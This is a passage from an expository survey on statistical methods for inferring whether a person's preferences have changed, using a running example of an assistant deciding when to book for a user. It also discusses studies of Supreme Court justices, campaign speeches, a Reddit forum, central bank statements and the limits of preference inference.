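Lower scores are better on both the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A one-state model, in which Maria's preference never changes and only her words vary, has two free parameters and scores 14.5 on AIC and 13.8 on BIC. The two-state solution in the table scores 20.6 and 17.9, so the model in which Maria never changed her mind is better on both criteria. Neither criterion is reliable with so few observations, but the result fairly reflects how little five statements can show. The earlier conclusion that she had probably changed her mind came largely from the invented probabilities, which already assumed two possible preferences and how she would talk under each.

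Held-out prediction is a more direct test. The observer fits the model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest, which could be data from other people or the later months of one person's record. Unlike the likelihood on the fitting data, the held-out score can fall when extra states only capture chance patterns.

These methods often leave some room for judgment. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, modelled mice choosing between two water spouts and found that BIC supported either two or three hidden intentions. They chose three because it made more biological sense. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, faced a harder choice with recordings of people steering a robot arm. Their held-out score was still improving at six intentions, the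 most they tried, but from five upwards the extra intentions covered tiny adjustments of the gripper, so they reported four. The model that predicted best had more states than anyone could name, which is a problem if the purpose is to find out what a person wants.

### What unlimited data could settle

More data would solve some of these problems, but whether it would solve all of them depends on identification. If two different sets of probabilities implied the same distribution over series of statements, no amount of data could show which set was correct.

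Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, showed that this is rare for HMMs. Their theorem covers a model with r hidden states and κ kinds of observation that has settled into its long-run pattern. Its parameters are generically identifiable, up to relabelling, from the joint probabilities of 2k + 1 consecutive observations, as long as

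C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Maria's model has two states and three kinds of statement. With k = 1 the left side is C(3, 2) = 3, so three consecutive statements are enough. An observer who knew exactly how often each of the 27 possible three-week sequences occurred could recover all her probabilities. A model with four to six states would need five consecutive statements.

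The proof treats the earlier weeks, the current week and the later weeks as three views of the current state, which are independent of each other once that state is fixed. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal then shows that three such views are usually enough to determine the model's probabilities, but two generally are not. Huang and colleagues point out that different HMMs can give the same frequency for every pair of consecutive observations and still give completely different estimates of the hidden states. They prove that pairs can suffice if certain observations are impossible in each state. That would require, for example, that Maria never says "go ahead" when she is cautious, and people are seldom that consistent.

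"Generically" means that exceptions exist but make up a vanishingly small share of all possible parameter values. One exception occurs when Maria is as likely to switch each week as to stay, because her statements then look like independent draws from a single mixture. Another occurs when she talks the same way in both states. Real people won't match either case exactly, but learning the probabilities for someone who comes close would take a very long record. Even in ordinary cases, a year of weekly statements contains only about fifty three-week sequences from which to estimate the frequencies of 27 possible sequences.

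The theorem also assumes that the number of states is known and that the model is correct. It guarantees that two states can be recovered along with the probabilities of the statements made in each, but it does not establish whether those states are preferences or something else, such as two audiences the person is addressing.

### Jumps and drift

In an HMM, Maria's preference can only jump from one state to another. That seems right for a decision to stop checking bookings, but less so for her trust in the assistant, which may grow a little every month. For gradual changes like this, statisticians use state-space models with a continuous hidden variable instead of a few separate states.

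The best-known example concerns judges. Scholars had mostly assumed that justices of the US Supreme Court keep the same policy positions throughout their careers. But *Do Political Preferences Change*, a study of 16 justices who each sat for ten or more terms, found that many had changed significantly. Martin and Quinn built a model that allows for this. Each justice has a position on a line from left to right, which other people can infer only from his or her votes. From one term to the next, the position follows a random walk:

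θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is a random step, usually small and equally likely to go either way. Their first estimates covered the justices of 1953 to 1999, and Martin and Quinn now publish scores for every justice since 1937.

Elff's model of party platforms is similar, but it pulls positions towards the average. If uₜ is a party's distance from the average position, then uₜ = φ · uₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is random noise. With φ at 0, a party's position would not depend on its previous one, and with φ at 1 it would follow a random walk. Elff estimated φ at 0.81 for economic policy, which means that a party's expected distance from the average shrinks by about a fifth at each election. He fitted the model with a form of EM that approximates the E-step by random simulation, because the exact calculation has no closed form.

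Elff found that the British Labour Party's move to the right looked like a gradual, interrupted drift. The shift in 1997, when the party stood as "New Labour" under Tony Blair, was not especially large, although many people would date the move to that year. The party had moved further in 1987.

The model's assumptions may account for part of that. Suppose the assistant tracks the largest sum Maria would let it spend without asking. She names €0 in each of four months and €100 in each of the next four. Suppose also that the model is a random walk, and that the variance of errors in what she says is twice the variance of the monthly steps. The smoothed estimates are then as follows:

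| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €100 | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| Random-walk estimate | €6 | €9 | €17 | €33 | €67 | €83 | €91 | €94 |

Maria's statements change abruptly once, but the model estimates a gradual change that began before she said anything different. This is because it assigns a single step of €100 a much lower probability than several smaller steps combined with some imprecise statements. Labour's drift might be real, or it might be a few jumps that the model has smoothed in the same way, and Elff's estimates alone can't show which.

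A change-point model errs in the opposite direction. Political scientists have applied one to 43 Supreme Court justices who served between 1937 and 2006. It is an HMM in which a justice holds one position until a sharp break, then moves to the next and never returns. Unlike a random walk, it gives a probability for the date of each break. But if a justice moved slightly to the left every year for twenty years, a model with a single break would report two stable periods with a sudden shift somewhere in the middle. After many rounds, Maria's table is also a change-point model, because her probability of going back to cautious has fallen to zero.

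If Maria's preference drifts, the assistant should raise its spending limit gradually, but if her preference jumps, the assistant should keep the old limit until it is fairly sure of the change and then switch completely.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two assumptions on mice in a maze. Their model, which switches between separate intentions, predicted the animals' moves better than one in which goals vary smoothly, and they concluded that intentions probably change in steps. But the two models also use different methods to infer a goal from behaviour, and this could explain some of the switching model's lead. In a simulated test, it did better even when both models had only one intention and nothing could change. A better test would compare models that differ only in how the goal is allowed to change.

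### Sampling instead of maximising

EM returns a single best estimate of the probabilities, with no measure of its uncertainty. Bayesian sampling estimates a distribution over the probabilities instead. The usual technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws a possible history of Maria's preference using the current probabilities, draws new probabilities that fit that history, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the probabilities are, given the data. The yearly Martin-Quinn Scores for the justices come from this kind of simulation.

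The method needs a prior, which is a distribution over the probabilities set before anyone sees the data. A prior can act like extra observations. Suppose earlier experience with other people counts as ten cautious weeks, one of which was followed by a switch to delegating. Adding these to Maria's expected counts gives (1 + 0.76) / (10 + 2.16), or about 0.14, for the probability of moving from cautious to delegating. EM alone gave 0.35 after the same round. The extra counts can also be added within EM, where they prevent the zeros in the last column of Maria's table. With only five statements, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The original guess of 0.10 was also an assumption, but using a prior makes the weight given to the assumption explicit.

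Allman and colleagues warn that interchangeable labels can cause major problems in a Bayesian analysis. If the sampler swaps the two states halfway through, averaging over all draws mixes cautious with delegating and makes them look the same. Requiring that the person say "ask" more often in the cautious state prevents this. It is also hard to tell when a chain of draws has run long enough, which is one reason Elff preferred independent samples.

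### Learning from actions

The same method works when the evidence is what someone does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a score for each outcome, from behaviour. It assumes that the person or animal mostly chooses actions that lead to high scores. Early versions also assumed a single reward function throughout. Babes and colleagues relaxed that assumption in 2011 with a form of EM that sorts whole sequences of behaviour into groups, each with its own reward function. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a later, similar use of EM that sorted students into types by their learning behaviour. Such methods can detect that two people want different things, but not that one person's preferences changed partway through.

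Zhu and colleagues allow that by letting the intention follow a Markov chain. Their E-step is the forward–backward calculation from Maria's example, and their M-step updates the transition probabilities with the same ratio of expected counts. Only the emission probabilities differ, because each intention has a reward function instead of a table of statements. The probability of an action depends on how much reward it leads to in the long run. The M-step therefore has to solve a small inverse problem for each intention, inferring its reward function from the animal's actions, with each action weighted by the probability that the animal had that intention at the time.

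In their main experiment, the maze had 127 junctions and endpoints, with water at one of them. For mice that had been kept short of water, the best model had two intentions, one leading straight to the water and the other back to the entrance. The algorithm had no information about thirst, and the researchers named the intentions "thirsty" and "tired" after looking at the routes. The mice usually started out thirsty, and switched from thirsty to tired more readily than from tired to thirsty.

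A mouse that has been drinking for an hour is more likely to lose interest in water than one that has just begun, but the Markov assumption doesn't allow for this. Sheng and colleagues replaced the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network that summarises everything the animal has done so far. They tested it on a simulated traveller whose chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points each time it hit a barrier, up to a limit of 90%. The network's estimates tracked this rise, and it recovered the traveller's two goals somewhat more accurately than the Markov version. On the mouse data, it had the best held-out score of the methods they compared.

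In these two experiments, the network's input at each step included the action the model was meant to explain. This probably raised its score relative to methods that must predict an action from the past alone. The method also works only on complete recordings. A variant that could estimate intentions as events unfold predicted about as well, but its reward functions were harder to interpret. An assistant that has to decide today whether to ask Maria would need such a variant.

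The methods so far group behaviour and infer the reasons for it at the same time. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead groups similar sequences of behaviour first, without fixing the number of groups in advance, and then infers a reward function for each group. This makes it easier to add a new kind of behaviour later, but the grouping can go wrong when a person takes the same action for different reasons. For example, Maria might approve a booking within a second because she trusts the assistant or because she is late for a train. If the first stage puts both approvals in one group, the second will infer a single reason for both.

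## How is text turned into evidence, and what have models of real speech found?

The models so far take labels such as "ask" and "go ahead" as input, but people speak in sentences, so someone first has to turn the sentences into labels, which researchers call coding. The main methods are to search for cue phrases, to measure how much of a text concerns each topic, and to have a language model label the speaker's stance. Each method discards most of what the person said and makes mistakes. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can't distinguish a coding mistake from something the person really said.

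### Cues, topics and stance labels

A cue phrase is a short string of words that researchers take as a sign of a state. If "just book it" is a cue for "go ahead", a program can find every use of it in Maria's messages, and anyone can read the list of cues and dispute it. But the program ignores the words around the cue, so "please don't just book it" would also count as "go ahead". Jones (2025), in *Ornithologist*, warns that word lists may miss negations for this reason. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) compares word lists with transformers, neural networks that process each word in the context of the others. On financial news, both showed similar broad movements over time, but the word lists compressed differences of degree, especially around neutral.

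A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. For example, it might describe Maria's messages as 70% travel and 30% money. Most topic models count words and ignore their order. "Ask me before you book" and "book before you ask me" contain the same words, so these models can't distinguish them. Topic models can show what Maria is talking about, but usually not what she wants done about it.

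The words that people use for a topic also change over the years. Vávra, Grün and Hofmarcher (2024), in *Evolving voices based on temporal Poisson factorisation*, allowed for this in a model of US Senate speeches from 1981 to 2016. In their model, the expected number of times that word v occurs in speech d is

λ(d, v) = Σₖ θ(d, k) · exp(h(k, v, t))

Here θ(d, k) is how much of speech d concerns topic k, and h(k, v, t) is how strongly topic k is associated with word v in period t, when the senator spoke. If h were fixed over time, a change in the words used to discuss a topic could look like a change in the senator's interests.

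A language model can be given a statement and written definitions of the labels, and it returns one label. It can take negation, order and context into account. The label still leaves out conditions and reasons, so "go ahead, unless it costs more than €500" becomes "go ahead". The model's mistakes are also harder to predict than those of a cue list, because nobody can look up why it returned a label.

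### How coding errors reach the emission probabilities

Let bⱼ(k) be the probability that a person in state j makes a statement of kind k, and m(k, c) the probability that the coder gives such a statement the label c. The HMM sees only the labels, so its emission probabilities are

b′ⱼ(c) = Σₖ bⱼ(k) · m(k, c)

Suppose the coder labels 80% of Maria's statements correctly and splits its mistakes evenly between the two wrong labels. When Maria is cautious, the probability of the label "ask" falls from 0.6 to 0.52, and that of "go ahead" rises from 0.1 to 0.17. An "ask" label is now about three times as likely when Maria is cautious as when she is delegating, down from six times. After her five statements, the filtered probability that she is delegating is 0.72, compared with 0.85 for a perfect coder. This is below the assistant's threshold of 0.8, so it would keep asking.

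Random mistakes like these only weaken the evidence. When expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the model to coded statements, it estimates b′ rather than b, so the emission probabilities already account for the mistakes and the assistant is suitably less sure.

Mistakes do more harm when they depend on something lasting, such as a message's subject. Suppose the coder reads most messages about travel as "go ahead" because people write them as short commands, and Maria travels mainly in spring. The labels will then show her delegating every spring, and more data will make the pattern look firmer. Switching to a newer version of the language model halfway through the record could also create a false change. A researcher can look for such problems by labelling a sample by hand, provided the sample covers different periods and subjects.

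### Presidential candidates' speeches

People often accuse American presidential candidates of changing their positions between the primaries, when they need their own party's voters, and the general election, when they need a broader electorate. *Measuring Ideological Proportions in Political Speeches* (Sim, Acree and colleagues, 2013) tried to measure such shifts in speeches from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns.

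To find cues, a political scientist on the team first labelled 112 books and 765 magazine issues, about 32.8 million words, as left, right or centre, and gave most of them a finer label such as "libertarian" or "religious left". The team then modelled how often each phrase occurred in each text, starting from the phrase's overall frequency and adding effects for the text's ideology, its topic, the magazine and the individual document. The topic effects matter because right-wing authors may write more about religion, which would otherwise make every religious phrase a sign of the right. A penalty set most of the effects to zero, and the phrases with a positive effect for an ideology became its cues. The team used only phrases of two or three words, because single words were harder to interpret, and found 8,483 cues. In an informal test, experts correctly matched about 70% of the ideologies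 to their cues.

The coding reduces each speech to its cues and the lags between them, where a lag is the number of other words before the next cue. In one passage, a speaker says that Ronald Reagan also faced an economic crisis but delivered a true recovery, with much faster growth than under Obama. The coding keeps only "Ronald Reagan", "President Reagan", "economic crisis", "unemployment rate", "economic growth", "job creation" and the lags, so it loses the recovery and the comparison with Obama. An average speech had about 3,000 words and 95 cues, so at least nine words in ten were counted only in the lags.

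The HMM has a state for each of twelve ideologies and one for background. Each step is from one cue to the next within a speech, rather than from week to week as in Maria's case. To compare periods, Sim and colleagues gave each candidate separate transition probabilities for each stage of the campaign and compared how much time the candidate spent in each ideology. Because the emission probabilities stayed the same across stages, a candidate who takes up a phrase because it polls well will appear to have moved towards the ideology that the phrase marks.

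A tree of ideologies determines the transitions. Left, right and centre branch off from the background state, and the finer ideologies branch off from left and right. To get from one ideology to another, the model walks along the branches:

p(i → j) = [ Π (1 − ζᵤ) · θᵤᵥ ] · ζⱼ

The product runs over each step from u to v on the path. At each point, the walk either stops, with probability ζ, or continues along a branch chosen with the probabilities in θ. Moving from libertarian to far right takes two steps, through "right", while moving from libertarian to far left takes four. The tree tends to make distant ideologies less likely to follow one another, and it uses about 24 free parameters to cover 144 possible transitions.

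The previous ideology matters less after a long lag. After a lag of ℓ words, the walk restarts from background with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^(ℓ+1). If ρ were 0.05, for example, the chance of a restart would be about 10% after a one-word lag and 60% after seventeen words. This seems reasonable, since a speaker who speaks several sentences without a cue may well have changed the subject.

Sim and colleagues fitted the model by Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, instead of EM. The sampler starts with a guess at the ideology behind every cue. It then draws a new ideology for each cue in turn, based on the current guesses for neighbouring cues and how often each ideology currently produces that cue. The team ran 75,000 rounds, discarded the first 25,000 and kept every tenth of the rest, which left 5,000 samples for each candidate. They used the cue lists as a prior, so the sampler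 could, and often did, move a cue to a different ideology if the speeches supported it.

Nobody knows the true share of libertarian talk in a speech, and the team doubted that human judges could estimate it objectively. They wrote down 13 hypotheses before running the model and counted how many of the specific statements under them came out as expected. They also tested a plain HMM without the tree, a version that restarts at every cue and so has no memory, and a version that never restarts:

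| Statements that came out as expected | Full model | Plain HMM | Always restarts | Never restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks, such as Republicans leaning right | 20 of 21 | 19 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Primary hypotheses | 45 of 51 | 37 of 50 | 40 of 51 | 41 of 51 |
| Of these: Republicans rarely sound far left or progressive | 29 of 32 | 21 of 31 | 27 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| All the other primary hypotheses | 16 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

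On the basic checks, the plain HMM wrongly placed three Republicans on the left, while the full model made one mistake. The two models did equally well on all the primary hypotheses except one, that Republicans rarely sound far left or progressive, on which the full model did better. "Rarely" was not defined in that hypothesis, and the team counted anything above 5% as a failure. The tree evidently helps to keep Republicans out of left-wing states, but these results don't show that it helps to detect change.

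The evidence on whether candidates move to the centre for the general election is mixed. Four of the six predictions about it held, including both about Romney in 2012. Contrary to prediction, the model placed Obama slightly further towards the progressive end in the 2008 general election than in the primaries. The difference for McCain was only two percentage points, well within the margin of error, and the data included just nine speeches from his primary campaign.

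Candidates' names caused a systematic error. The model treated phrases that mention John McCain as cues for the right, because right-wing authors wrote about him more. It therefore counted Obama's criticisms of McCain by name as right-wing talk, which added four percentage points in total to Obama's share for the right. Nominees presumably name their opponent more often in the general election than in the primaries. If so, the error makes each nominee appear to move towards the other side just when the theory predicts a move to the centre. The team suggested removing the names in future work.

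Sim and colleagues warn that their model measures the ideology candidates express, which may not match what they believe. They also assume that candidates choose their words to signal common cause with an audience. If so, Romney could have sounded more moderate in autumn 2012 without changing any of his views.

### Newcomers to an online forum

Members of an online forum have less reason than candidates to tailor each sentence to voters, and they leave long records. *The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online* (Perry and DeDeo, 2021) examines what attracts newcomers to a Reddit forum devoted to "the Red Pill" and what keeps them there. The Red Pill is a sexist ideology that mixes advice on fitness and dating with theories about women, status and politics.

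They fitted a model with 100 topics to about 3.2 million posts and dropped 17 topics that had no real subject, such as automated messages. They then measured how often each pair of topics occurred together:

Rᵢⱼ = log₂ ( pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ · pⱼ) )

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that topics i and j appear in the same post, so Rᵢⱼ is positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance. A clustering algorithm used these values to sort the remaining 83 topics into five groups: self-help, pickup advice, men's rights, status, and "neoreactionary" politics, which blames feminism and hidden elites for social decline.

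For the HMM, Perry and DeDeo selected 39,838 people who first posted between 2016 and 2019, had never posted in a related forum, but had posted elsewhere on Reddit. The hidden state is a person's current interests, and the observation is the dominant topic of each post. To show why this helps, they describe two users who both write against racism, one as a libertarian and the other as a socialist, and who can be told apart only by their other posts.

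The number of states has to be set before running EM, so Perry and DeDeo chose it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Each additional state adds about eighty emission probabilities, one for nearly every topic. A new state improves the AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one for each added probability, or more than eighty in all. They chose seven states, plus one for entering and leaving the forum. With this many posts, the required improvement would have been at least five times as large under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which might have led to fewer states.

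Two of the seven states describe what Perry and DeDeo call tourists, who made up 87% of newcomers and left after a few posts on whatever the forum was discussing. The other 13%, the residents, wrote 62% of the posts. The split results partly from the method, because the model treats leaving as a transition and so can separate people by how soon they leave as well as by what they write about.

Each of the other five states leans towards one group of topics. The table shows where residents start, where they spend their time and where they go next:

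| State | Residents who start there | Share overall | Average posts before moving on | Most common next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help | 30% | 14% | 8 | Leave (38%), neoreactionary (23%) |
| Pickup advice | 18% | 18% | 19 | Leave (36%), self-help (36%) |
| Men's rights | 13% | 12% | 10 | Neoreactionary (37%), leave (21%) |
| Status | 12% | 32% | 29 | Neoreactionary (34%), leave (26%) |
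| Neoreactionary | 27% | 24% | 13 | Leave (39%), men's rights (21%) |

Perry and DeDeo conclude that practical advice draws people in and explanations of the world keep them. Self-help is the most common starting point but accounts for only 14% of posts overall, while status accounts for 12% of starting points and 32% of posts. Much of this difference could arise without anyone changing their interests, because people who write about status write more. If every resident stayed in their first state for the number of posts in the table and then left, status would still account for about 25% of posts and self-help for 17%.

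Length of stay raises a similar problem. People who began with self-help stayed for a median of 7.9 months, but those who later moved to the status state stayed for a median of 18.5. Perry and DeDeo describe such explanations as having powerful effects on how long people stay. However, the difference could arise without any such effect, because people who stay longer have more chances to move. If everyone had the same constant chance of leaving, with a median stay of 7.9 months, and a few people moved to the status state at random times with no effect on when they left, those who moved would still have a median stay of about 19 months.

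Real newcomers don't fit these assumptions exactly. People who went from status to self-help stayed only slightly longer than others who began with status (14.8 months against 14.0), whereas the same calculation would predict a much larger difference. The calculation still shows that the bias can be as large as the reported effect. People who were more committed from the start may also have been more likely to take up the theories and to stay. A fairer comparison would take everyone still active after six months, separate those who had already moved to the status state from those who hadn't, and see which group stayed longer from then on. This would still leave differences in commitment, which only an experiment could remove.

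The topic coding also doesn't record which side a person takes. The neoreactionary group includes a topic of words for arguing, such as "logic", "evidence" and "fallacy". In one of Perry and DeDeo's example posts for this topic, the writer accuses another member of misusing a scientific article. Someone who comes to the forum to dispute its claims could therefore end up in the neoreactionary state. A comment's topic also depends partly on the post it answers, so a change in what others are discussing can look like a change in the person.

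### Central banks

Central banks publish regular statements about interest rates, and researchers can check a score computed from the text against the bank's later decisions. Economists call a statement hawkish if it favours tighter policy, usually higher rates to hold down inflation, and dovish if it favours looser policy to support jobs and growth. Researchers now often use language models to label each sentence or paragraph and average the labels over the document. In *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026), which covers ten years of statements by Brazil's central bank, 33% of the 1,498 passages were hawkish, 18% dovish and 42% neutral.

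Context makes the task difficult. In *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence*, Yao, Chai and colleagues (2025) point out that a "strong" labour market can be a dovish signal in a weak economy and a hawkish one in an overheated one. They compared models with human labels of texts by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), using the F1 score. This combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and is 1 for a perfect match. Averaged over the three labels, GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 without special training, and their own system, trained to reason about how policy affects the economy, scored 0.73. *Op-Fed* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 0.57 for GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a similar task. Newer models may well do better. Yao and colleagues also measured their system's uncertainty about each label and found more mistakes where it was higher. An HMM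 could use such a measure to give doubtful labels less weight.

Jones, at the Reserve Bank of Australia, tried to make the labels easier to inspect. The system matches each paragraph to some of 66 topics, and each topic has a decision tree of questions written by Jones, such as whether the text describes inflation as a risk. A language model picks each answer from a fixed set, so a reader can trace how it reached a label. Jones also labelled 100 randomly chosen paragraphs by hand. With three possible labels, the better of the two small models agreed with Jones on 65% of the paragraphs and the other on 54%. Always guessing the most common label would have agreed on 38%. Jones used the same decision trees to label the paragraphs, so this tests whether the models apply the trees correctly more than whether the trees are right.

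If a coder of Maria's statements were right 65% of the time, with its mistakes evenly spread, an "ask" label would be only about twice as likely from a cautious Maria as from a delegating one. Averaging over the many sentences in a central bank's statement reduces random mistakes but doesn't remove a bias shared across sentences. Both of Jones's models labelled text as slightly more hawkish than Jones did. A constant bias would matter little for tracking change, but one that grew when inflation was high would exaggerate that change.

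People disagree about these labels too. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) compares three language models with three human raters on 224 news articles. For ten articles, each rater chose a different label, so there was no majority and the researchers left them out when comparing the models with the majority view. This removes some of the hardest cases and probably makes the models look a little better. The researchers also compared each model with each rater on all 224 articles, which avoids the problem.

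Different automatic measures often agree. Jones found moderately high to very high correlations between several scores of the Australian bank's texts, including one that JP Morgan publishes. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) had six language models label the same sentences. It found no sign that Chinese models diverged from the rest, as others had reported for predictions of how firms would do. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. One of the scores in Jones's comparison also came from a classifier trained on another language model's labels.

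Older word lists can give quite different results from newer methods. *From Tone to Trajectory* (Feldkircher, Kardos and Nielbo, 2026) compared the two on statements by the Fed and the European Central Bank. For the newer method, the researchers wrote short lists of typical hawkish and dovish phrases and had a language model turn each phrase into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The difference between the average hawkish vector and the average dovish one gives a direction, and a text's score is how far it lies along that direction. For both banks, more hawkish scores went with higher rates at the next meeting. The word list's hawkish score had no clear relationship with the European Central Bank's next decision, and for the Fed, higher scores were weakly associated with lower rates.

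For the Fed, average scores for policy and the economic outlook explained 29% of the variation in the next rate change, adjusted for the number of predictors, compared with 10% for the word lists. For the European bank, the figures were 6% and 5%. Adding the change in tone from the beginning to the end of a statement raised them to 42% and 21%. In a similar test, Jones correctly classified 79% of the Australian bank's decisions as tighter, looser or unchanged using one model's scores, and 76% using the other's. Always guessing the most common outcome would have been right 73% of the time.

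These tests show that the scores help predict later decisions, but that may not be because they measure preferences. Rates often move in the same direction for several meetings, so a statement explaining this month's increase will help predict the next one. Neither Jones's regression nor the main ones by Feldkircher and colleagues include the latest decision as a predictor, so they don't show how much the text adds. The most hawkish sentence in the European bank's statements was "Price rises have also become more broadly based", from March 2022. It describes the economy, and a committee whose preferences had not changed might have written it.

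### Checking a model when nobody knows the true preference

None of these researchers knew what the speakers wanted, so each had to check the model against something else. Human labels test whether a program's interpretation of a text matches people's. A program with a perfect score would interpret "just book it" as well as Maria's colleagues do, but they could all be wrong about what she wants.

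Comparing a model's results with expert expectations is a different test. Sim and colleagues could show that their results matched what experts believed about the candidates, but a model that merely reproduced the same conventional wisdom would also pass. Where the results differed from expert opinion, as they did on Obama's progressive talk in 2008, the test can't show whether the model or the experts were wrong. It is best at catching gross errors, such as the plain HMM's placement of the Republicans Rick Perry and Newt Gingrich on the left.

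Predicting behaviour other than writing gets closer to measuring preferences, because it tests whether the hidden state explains more than word choice. Mukherjee, Lamba and Weikum (2017), in *Item Recommendation with Evolving User Preferences and Experience*, combined an HMM with a topic model to follow reviewers of films, beer, food and news. Their hidden state is the reviewer's experience, which can only stay the same or rise by one level at a time. Using it, they predicted ratings with 5% to 35% less squared error than earlier methods. The state is evidently useful, but any lasting trait that affects both what people write and how they rate things, such as a growing wish to sound like an expert, could produce the same gain.

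Perry and DeDeo had neither expert predictions nor a separate measure of what newcomers believed. They inferred that a person was in the status state from that person's writing about status, which is also what the state predicts. A private survey of some of the same people could have shown whether those who moved from self-help to status had changed their views or had only learned what the forum rewards.

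The Fed comes closest to providing a second source of evidence about the same people. It publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years, and *Op-Fed* labels the stances that individual members took in them. Researchers could compare those stances with the public statement that the members agreed on at the time. But members now know that the transcripts will be published, and they are also trying to persuade one another, so even this fuller record of what they said doesn't establish what they wanted.

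## When can a changed preference be told from a changed situation or audience?

Suppose the assistant renames Maria's "cautious" and "delegating" states "manager present" and "alone", and assumes that what she wants never changes. She says "ask" 60% of the time when her manager is reading along, to look careful, and "go ahead" 60% of the time when she is alone. Each week there is a 10% chance that the manager starts or stops reading along, the same as the chance of a change of mind in the original model. Every probability is the same as before, so the probability of her five statements is still about 0.003.

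The other results carry over too. The 0.85 in week five becomes the probability that Maria is alone, and in the most probable history the manager stops reading along after week two. EM would fit both versions equally well to a record of any length. Checking which state produces more "ask"s doesn't tell them apart either, because a cautious wish and a watching manager would both make her say "ask".

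The renamed model doesn't determine what she wants either. She may have always wanted to delegate and asked for checks only for her manager's benefit, or she may have always wanted to be consulted but spoken carelessly when nobody was reading.

Bayes' rule shows why more statements can't decide between the stories. Let A be the story in which her preference changes, B the story in which only her audience changes, and O her statements. Then

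P(A | O) / P(B | O) = [ P(A) / P(B) ] × [ P(O | A) / P(O | B) ]

The last fraction is always 1. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that theories making the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. If the assistant starts out thinking A is three times as likely as B, it will still think so after five hundred weeks.

These starting odds can determine what the assistant should do. Suppose they are three to one. If B means that Maria wanted to delegate all along, the probability that she wants to delegate in week five is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.89. This is above the 0.8 threshold, so the assistant should book. If B means that she wanted to be asked all along, the probability is only 0.64, so the assistant should ask.

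### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result about actions. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, the process that leads from wants to actions, including any mistakes and biases. If B is everything the person would do in every possible situation, an explanation is any pair for which

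p(R) = B

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces it whatever the person wants. This theorem assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

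Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, some absurd explanations of Maria's behaviour are among the simplest:

| What Maria wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She does what she does regardless |
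| To do exactly what she does, at every moment | She always picks what she wants most |
| To avoid exactly what she does, at every moment | She always picks what she wants least |

Any explanation of her behaviour, however sensible, contains a program for that behaviour, because running p on R produces B. A few more lines turn that program into any row of the table. So if K is the length of the shortest program and c the length of those extra lines, then for every explanation (p, R) that fits,

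K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + c

A sensible explanation can similarly be reversed without changing the behavior it predicts. If Maria wants R and decides by process p, then someone who wants the exact opposite and decides by a process that gets everything backwards would behave identically. Written as programs, the two explanations differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, the last part of the argument, which is that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation of a person has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such details, and it would also depend on judgments about what counts as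 a mistake, which vary between cultures and within one person over time.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, so the correct explanation could be the shortest in a language designed for that purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express operations such as picking the highest score in a few lines. The objection is fairly weak because ordinary languages can do this.

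Another objection is that the same argument would count against Occam's razor in physics, where it works well, because a physicist could also reverse one part of a theory and reverse another to compensate. But two physical theories that make the same predictions are equally useful to someone who wants predictions. The assistant needs to know what Maria wants so that it can act accordingly, and reversing her wants reverses what it should do. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* draws the same distinction between predicting people and working out their preferences in order to satisfy them.

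A better version of the objection is that the wrong explanation needs extra minus signs. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so even a few bits matter. But the minus signs need not count against the wrong explanation, because a program that searches for the lowest score is about as short as one that searches for the highest.

People work out each other's wants every day, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. An example would be that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy and they know the facts.

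Knowing how someone reaches a decision would also help. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This would work only if the observer knew what each of the program's variables stood for, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

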